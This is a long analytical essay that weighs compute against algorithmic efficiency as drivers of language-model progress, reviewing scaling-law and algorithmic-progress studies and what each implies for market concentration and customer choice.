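# Will AI be built by a few firms with huge training runs or by many with better algorithms, and will customers find one that fits their outlook?

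## Two possible AI industries and the terms for comparing them

The AI assistants that people use for writing, programming and advice run on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. These models have improved for two broad reasons: developers have used more computation to make them, and have found methods that get more out of the same computation. Only a few organisations can pay for the largest amounts of computation, but a better method may be open to many more, because an idea is easy to copy once it is known. So the balance between the two affects how many firms can build a first-rate AI, and perhaps also whether customers with firm convictions can find one that suits them.

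In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides from the research group MIT FutureTech, Neil Thompson contrasts two outcomes. If only big models have advanced capabilities, he expects a natural monopoly, a market that one or a few suppliers can serve more cheaply than many could. A few companies or countries would dominate, the technology would be expensive and have a large environmental footprint, and poorer countries would fall well behind. Protecting the models from theft would be vital, because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. If small models are advanced too, the technology would spread widely, giving both developing countries and cybercriminals better tools, and its environmental footprint would be smaller.

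Thompson's contrast concerns which models turn out to be good, but a forecaster also needs names for the causes. Progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs and experiments in a *compute-led world*, and mainly on accumulated ideas that developers with modest compute can find and use in an *algorithm-led world*. The actual industry lies somewhere between these extremes, because every large training run uses years of accumulated ideas, and testing an idea takes computation. Neither cause guarantees the outcome that seems to go with it, since a firm that pays for an enormous training run can give the resulting model away.

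### Training runs, scaling laws and effective compute

A *training run* is the computation that turns data into a model. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During the run, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times.

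Prediction of this kind is only one stage of the work, as Stanley (2025) explains in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Developers first gather and filter the data. They pre-train a general base model on that text, then post-train it for use with chosen examples, human ratings or problems that have checkable answers. After that, each user query requires further computation, called inference. Stanley writes that when inference is cheap, the economics resemble a railroad's, with a huge cost to build and a low cost per journey. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost over $100 million to train.

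*Compute* means the operations used to develop or run a model, or the chips that perform them. Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give a rule of thumb of about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens, the largest sizes in their experiments, would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

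Kaplan's team wanted to know what such computation buys. They trained models from 768 parameters upwards, on varying amounts of text, and measured the *loss*: the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute grew, provided that the other two did not run short. A regularity of this kind is a *scaling law*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the general form as

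L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is compute (or model size, or data). L∞ is a floor that no amount of C can break through, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to experiments. When α is small, a large multiple of compute buys a modest fall in loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and put α for compute at about 0.050, so that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, and *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model, with no claim to be universal.

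*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods or data that reaches the same capability with less compute. One example is the correction of advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who told developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts that advice as a mistake, which the field corrected only in 2022 with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The new rule shifted more of the compute to training on additional text, which gave developers more capable models for the same total compute.

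*Effective compute* combines both sources of progress by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base date. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP at the base date, and now uses ten times as much compute with methods three times as efficient. The new run has thirty times the effective compute, so the new model should perform about as well as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the old methods.

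*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a later fit of the scaling law, with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and a floor of 1.7. On that fit, 10²⁴ FLOP gives a loss of about 1.90, and thirty times as much compute gives about 1.82. This means the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from about 15 percent to about 16. The small change in loss may understate the gain in usefulness. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a model may have to master the rules of arithmetic just to predict the few tokens in a large body of text that depend on them. They also argue that, because the curve flattens, developers on small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the leaders.

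An *open-weight model* is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, so people can benefit from a training run without having paid for it. Developers keep other models on machines they control and offer customers access as a service, on the developers' terms.

### Many small insights or a few large ones

People argued about what drives AI progress well before useful language models existed. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a debate, mostly in blog posts, about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The posts and a later live debate appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

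Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use its own tools to build better ones. The team looked as well placed as any small group to get far ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" on top of the few key ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was a different kind of problem. In their live debate in 2011, he guessed that the field needed about ten more deep insights. An audience member asked whether the number mattered because many small insights take longer to accumulate. Hanson agreed, and added that small insights also leak to other groups.

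Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how big the ideas behind AI would be and how easily they would spread, so their dispute does not map directly onto compute against algorithms. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, yet he expected a single winner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of how the predictions fared, cites his rough estimate that a desktop computer of 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson gave more credit to cheaper hardware and expected the gains to spread across the world. An algorithm-led world, as defined above, has many developers because its ideas are numerous or hard to keep secret. If one team held a single decisive secret, it could gain a monopoly without any huge training run.

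A decade after the debate, Hanson returned to this point in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* and proposed a test. If AI advances arrive in unusually large lumps, citations in machine learning should be more unequal than in other fields. He expected no great difference. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* evaluates the original predictions and judges Hanson's clearly better on the importance of compute, since the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. It also leans toward Hanson on the number of insights, but readers dispute that judgment in the comments, and the two men's wording was too loose to settle the question.

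In *The Bitter Lesson*, a famous argument for the power of computation, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. In 1997 a program using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that relied on hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

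Sutton values search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows. Both are ideas, so readers who sometimes take the essay to mean that ideas don't matter are misreading it. He expected computation to grow because the cost of each unit was falling, which helps everyone who buys chips. His argument doesn't require spending that only a few firms can afford.

Ten months after Sutton's essay, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that supported the case for size with measurements. They found that a network's shape mattered little compared with its scale. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. A developer could now estimate in advance how much a bigger run would lower the loss, which made very large spending easier to defend.

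### From the source of progress to the customer

A forecast about customers' choice depends on a chain of effects. The source of progress affects the cost of competing, which affects how many developers keep competing. The number of developers affects the variety of AI on offer, which affects whether a given customer finds a good fit. If every link in this chain held, the two industries would look like this.

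| Link | Compute-led world | Algorithm-led world |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of competing | Rises with each generation of models | Stays within reach of modest budgets |
| Developers near the frontier | Few | Many |
| AI on offer | A few products for a mass market | Many products, some for particular groups |
| Fit with the customer | Good for some, a compromise for others | Good for most |

None of the links is secure, starting with the first. Better algorithms don't necessarily make it cheaper to compete, because the leaders can use them too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally from an improvement. The larger developer may even benefit more. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind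 most current language models, over the design it replaced grows with scale. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect raises the highest level possible. More firms can then match last year's best model but still be unable to match this year's.

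High costs do not always mean few developers. Open-weight models let a newcomer start from somebody else's training run. Rivals can also copy innovations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that if many developers can do this easily, another lab catches up shortly after the breakthrough. Conversely, few developers may survive even when entry is cheap. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor outruns the rest. One was that users may prefer the same product as everyone else, whatever its quality.

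Variety depends on more than the number of developers. Ten developers who train on much the same text and court the same large customers may end up with nearly interchangeable products, even without colluding, while a single developer could offer one model with settings for many tastes. Hanson's list also includes the case where competitors may all survive because each can adapt to a different niche. Whether differences of conviction create niches large enough to support a developer depends on customer demand rather than on chips or algorithms.

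A market may also offer many AIs that differ in price, speed and programming skill but have nothing for a customer who objects to how they handle religion. That customer needs a better *fit*, which is the degree to which an AI's behaviour on contested matters agrees with a customer's outlook. A person's *outlook* is his or her values, political and religious views, and preferences about how an AI should answer contested questions. The word "aligned" can describe an AI that shares a person's outlook, but researchers usually use it for an AI that does what its user or developer intends.

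A Catholic teacher might ask an AI for a lesson plan on euthanasia. The AI could follow all her instructions about length, age group and format but fit her outlook badly because it treats personal autonomy as the obvious starting point throughout. Another AI might share her starting point but write the lesson for children five years younger than she specified.

The two senses overlap in a perfectly obedient AI, which would write from any outlook on request, so a single supplier could in principle serve everyone. The teacher would still have to notice the assumption and know how to ask for a different one every time, and the product's developer would have to allow it. How much choice customers have in an AI market therefore depends mostly on the second sense, and an AI can do very well by the first without settling that question.

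## Measuring how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms

Developers usually improve their methods and buy more compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell from a single better model which change made it better. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing many models. If two models used equal compute and one scores higher, something other than compute explains the difference. If a new model matches an old one's score with a tenth of the compute, methods or data have become ten times as efficient, at least for that test. Researchers combine hundreds of these comparisons using a regression, a statistical fit that estimates several influences at once.

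*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a regression to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" means any private technique that lets a firm get more from its compute than its rivals do.

### From test scores to multiples of compute

Mertens and colleagues took most of their models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The leaderboard listed each model's size and scores. To estimate training compute, they looked up the amount of training text in release papers and applied the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. They used scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They also added closed models from other lists, but had to rely on an outsider's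 estimates of compute for the largest of these.

A percentage is awkward to use in a regression, because it can't pass 100 and the last few points are the hardest to gain. They therefore turned each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 takes a model from 50 percent to 73, but from 90 percent only to 96. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model

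where c is training compute, β₀ is a constant, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period term is the average advantage of later models over those of the first year, after allowing for compute and developer, and stands for progress that the whole field shares. The developer term is a firm's average advantage over small developers, which is its secret sauce. The model term is everything left over, such as a good or bad choice in fine-tuning.

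The last step is to convert these advantages into equivalent compute. In the fit, β was 0.79, meaning that tenfold compute gives an advantage of 0.79. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, October 2022 to September 2023, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. By the same conversion, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times, but their errors are so large that the true advantage could be zero.

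### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores, the developer for about 18 percent and the release period for about 3. The other 47 percent was specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor improves the fit over every possible order of adding the factors. Among the ten major developers alone, compute's share was 45 percent.

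The large remainder is partly due to the data. 770 of the leaderboard's entries are based on only 211 base models, so many entries are different adaptations of the same training run, with the same compute but different scores. Still, within a single firm, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency converted compute into performance 41 times as well as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues also studied how the best models became so good, which shares of variation across hundreds of mostly small models don't explain. They compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that passed a fixed low score of 15 percent. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the change in log-odds.

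| Factor | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 percent: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the top, compute rose almost 5,000-fold. The logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, and multiplying it by 0.79 gives about 2.9. The shared 7.5-fold gain has a logarithm of 0.87, which gives about 0.7 when multiplied by 0.79. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 percent. The extra compute alone would have raised that to about 89 percent, and the shared progress alone to about 46 percent. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent, which is lower than its compute would predict.

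Mertens and colleagues also estimate the share of the top model's performance that compute explains. It is 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, which they summarise as 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. The changes in the table are more useful for forecasting, because a share of total performance depends on the starting point chosen. On a harder mathematics test, the compute share was 75 percent at the start and 73 percent at the end, and the shared gain was 11-fold.

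Below the frontier, the compute needed to pass 15 percent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, though they give no details of that calculation.

Compute dominates the frontier comparison and efficiency dominates the other, mainly because the two hold different things fixed. The shared gain is +0.7 in both. Leaders at the frontier add compute as fast as they can, so a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is small relative to the increase in scale. In the other comparison, researchers look for the smallest model with nearly the same score, so efficiency has to make up for all the compute saved. A firm that only wants to match an old score can use the same 7.5-fold gain to cut its compute by 87 percent.

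Mertens and colleagues conclude from this that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, while better methods mostly make existing abilities cheaper. If they are right, compute would largely determine who builds the most capable models, while algorithms would matter more for less capable ones.

### Checking the 5,000-fold rise

The case for compute at the frontier depends heavily on two models, and both are doubtful choices. The study's figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is one of the outsider's estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month as the study, says only that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would have risen about 250-fold from Llama 2 70B. That increase would be worth 1.9 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear.

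The starting point matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, and it was far stronger than Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Going from the middle of that range to 2 × 10²⁶ is about a tenfold increase, which adds 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress, so compute and shared progress contribute almost equally. This calculation uses the coefficients from Mertens and colleagues, which would shift somewhat if they refitted their model with new compute figures. Still, it shows how much the 80 to 90 percent figure depends on which AI models are compared.

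The researchers did repeat the analysis without the outsider's estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the last top model. Compute still contributed about twice as much as shared progress, 1.5 against 0.7. But the published components for this comparison add up to 1.2, while the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.8, so only the ranking of compute above shared progress deserves any weight.

The coefficients also change with the sample. Among the larger half of the major developers' models (61 models), the coefficient for tenfold compute is only 0.47, and the shared advantage of the last period is 0.80. These convert to a shared efficiency gain of about 51-fold, compared with about 2.2-fold for all 122 of the major developers' models. Neither result is precise with so few models, and the headline figure of 7.5 should carry a margin of error at least as wide as the range from 2.2 to 51.

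Undisclosed compute is a problem for every study of this kind. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That tenfold uncertainty corresponds to 0.79 in the regression, more than the entire shared gain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores, so regressing scores on that figure partly recovers the assumption used to infer it.

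### Yearly rates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually want a rate per year. The middles of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so a 7.5-fold gain averages roughly 3.5-fold a year. The gain was uneven, though. Models from the middle period already had an advantage of 0.70, and the regression showed no further shared gain after that. Three periods are too few to tell whether this was a real pause or noise.

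The most commonly quoted rate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took a scaling law for loss with separate terms for parameters and training text, and let the effective amount of each grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if better methods made every model larger and every dataset longer. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

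One of the paper's authors has since criticised it in Epoch AI's newsletter. The model wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and a critic has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval for the yearly gain widened to 1.5 to 64 times.

Another weakness is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. To estimate the effect of compute, they compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each generation, which were built by the same recipe, so the differences between them come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of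 the natural logarithm of compute. They then removed the part of each frontier model's capability that compute explains, and found that the rest rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The first step used only twelve models. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using the Llama 2 generation alone and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 generation alone, and the full range of the gain is from 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to check whether better methods help large training runs more than small ones.

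A much higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. The author took a dozen thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each, drew a line through the successive models that had passed it with the least compute so far. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data was about 60-fold.

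The individual slopes ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest begins with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and another very large model accounted for the whole result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The author expected a slope of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

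| Source | Period or sample | What falls or rises | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given performance | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, without distilled ones at the second step | Frontier capability beyond what compute explains | About 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a level already reached | 16–60× |

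Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the two estimates measure different things. A follower knows that the target is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the stronger model's compute doesn't appear in the smaller model's total. MIRI's author kept them, which is reasonable because followers will go on using whatever help they can get. His figures also cover later years and include gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper leaves out. The choice of performance threshold can also change the estimate. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image-recognition models, difficult thresholds made algorithms appear responsible for nearly all the improvement, because older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach them.

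To divide frontier progress between compute and algorithms, a forecaster needs growth rates measured at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which gives compute 59 percent of the growth. With a sixfold efficiency gain, compute's share is 47 percent. MIRI's twentyfold figure would reduce it to 35 percent, but that figure describes how much less compute others need to repeat an achievement, so it can't show how the leaders first reached it.

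The capability scale from Ho and colleagues gives a similar split. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute roughly 0.3 of that (range 0.1 to 0.5) to better methods and data at fixed compute. Together with the recalculation from GPT-4, this suggests that compute supplies about half of frontier progress, with wide uncertainty in both directions, and that the 80 to 90 percent estimated by Mertens and colleagues is near the top of the plausible range.

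Some researchers doubt that even threefold a year reflects a steady supply of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer amount to a less than tenfold gain over about seven years. It tests this on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. It attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning methods (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). The breakdown is a guess, but it matters for competition because a developer can read about a better method and may still have to pay for better data.

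Newer work has not settled the rate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 2024 estimate. It also gives a rate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the price of running open-weight models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The author who criticised the 2024 estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter now guesses 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

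### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train. Around September 2024, developers learned to use post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that this could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

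OpenAI seems to have taken advantage of this with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still scores higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI couldn't yet apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because that would have taken more experiments, time and post-training data than it had, and it was under pressure from competitors.

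A regression on final training runs would attribute GPT-5's gains to algorithms rather than compute. But Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, including those needed to make the new methods work. So even though the final run was cheaper, a rival with a small budget could not have developed the model the same way.

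Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute that such models use while answering. They report that adding them back makes frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. The omission affects their endpoint, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was already ahead of GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, who found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes reasoning models at their highest effort but doesn't count the compute they use to answer. In one of its comparisons, a new model from the Chinese developer Qwen matched and passed an older model using a tenth as much training compute, but cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

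Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because developers were expanding post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further increases would then cost as much as increases in pre-training. Informal estimates from 2026 fit that expectation. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. It bases this on chips that together draw 300 megawatts and can perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Three months at 40 percent of that speed comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same total and says that Mythos 5 probably reached it. These calculations show how much training the firms' chips allowed, and the actual training runs may have differed. If GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ is five times as large, which equals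 one year's growth at the long-run rate.

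## Checking whether better algorithms help small developers or large ones

Better methods and data may account for about half of the progress at the frontier, but developers with little compute may not benefit. Some improvements save the same fraction of compute in every training run, while others help only in runs that few organisations can afford. A forecaster can check whether a new method's benefit grows with scale, how much compute its discovery took, and who can copy it soonest.

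Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an innovation compute-independent if it improves efficiency at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps disproportionately at high compute. Compute savings vary widely between methods. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, using the Transformer at large scale is equivalent to having 10 to 50 times the compute, while multi-query attention, a later change that lets a model handle long texts with less memory, saves no training compute.

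### Gains that grow with compute

The estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year implies a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions that could explain this gain.

The researchers began with ablations, replacing one part of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer at a time with an older version to see how much that part contributed. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. The largest reduction in compute, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each block of the network instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave a 1.67-fold reduction, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold. Different schedules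 for the size of the weight adjustments changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains from four changes to the Transformer since 2017 had multiplied, the total would have been 3.55-fold. When Gundlach's team made all four changes, the gain was only 1.33-fold on their fitted curves, or 2.7-fold when they compared individual training runs. They suspect that the parts of a modern model work well together, so an old part does worse in a modern model than it did in a model of its own time. Forecasters who multiply published gains will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

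Improvements of this size can't add up to 22,000, so the team tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained three designs at a range of sizes. The oldest was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can instead draw directly on any earlier token. The team trained an early Transformer, without the four later changes, and a modern one. The largest models had 20 to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a curve for how far the loss lies above a floor of 1.9 when training compute is C:

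LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later changes help a large run about as much as a small one. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting the first two expressions equal shows that an LSTM needs about C^0.328 / 13,000 times as much compute to match an early Transformer trained with compute C. The table applies this formula.

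| Compute used for the Transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Gain from the four later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 times as much | About 1.3× |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 times as much | About 1.3× |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times as much | About 1.3× |
| 10²² | 1,300 times as much | About 1.3× |

Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with the later Chinchilla rule also helps more as training runs get larger. Gundlach's team calculated this without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla rule is right and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. By their formula, the waste is about 7 percent at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Kaplan's advice takes 3.4 times the necessary compute at 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. They concede that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

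For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical leading model of 2023, they calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from the change to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. The 22,000-fold figure is still about 6.5 times this total, and the team suggests better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation as possible explanations.

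At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the whole decade, while the computing power a dollar buys rose about 32-fold. By those estimates, someone training tiny models gained more from cheaper hardware than from better algorithms.

The 88 percent depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level at which the team adds up the gains. Epoch AI objects that the pattern of scale dependence could change over so wide a range. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent, the total ranged widely, from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and better settings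 might narrow the gap.

Other evidence suggests that the study understates how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

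There is less evidence about post-training. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which works poorly below a certain model size because the model almost never produces a correct answer to reward. For this reason, Forethought thinks it likely that the gains depend strongly on scale, but nobody has published a curve of gain against compute like the one for the Transformer.

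Scale dependence also complicates the yearly rates in the previous section. If a developer adopts mixture-of-experts once and then invents nothing, but trains a larger model each year, its methods will seem to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Yet their efficiency will stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Some of the progress that regressions attribute to algorithms may therefore come from larger training runs, which would put the industry closer to a compute-led world than an even split suggests.

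### The compute behind a discovery

A method that mainly benefits large developers may still come from a small team. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their earlier models. He chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the hardware's capacity in operations per second, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

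The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One modern H100, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, could do that much computation in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that the results would be equally good. But an innovation of this kind could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a training run across many chips, used equipment equivalent to about 50 H100s.

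Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect, since researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute or run their chips for longer. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

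The count gives every innovation equal weight, although their value varies greatly. RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalisation, took more than three times as much compute to develop as the Transformer, but its advantage over the previous method was 9 percent in Gundlach's ablations. Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

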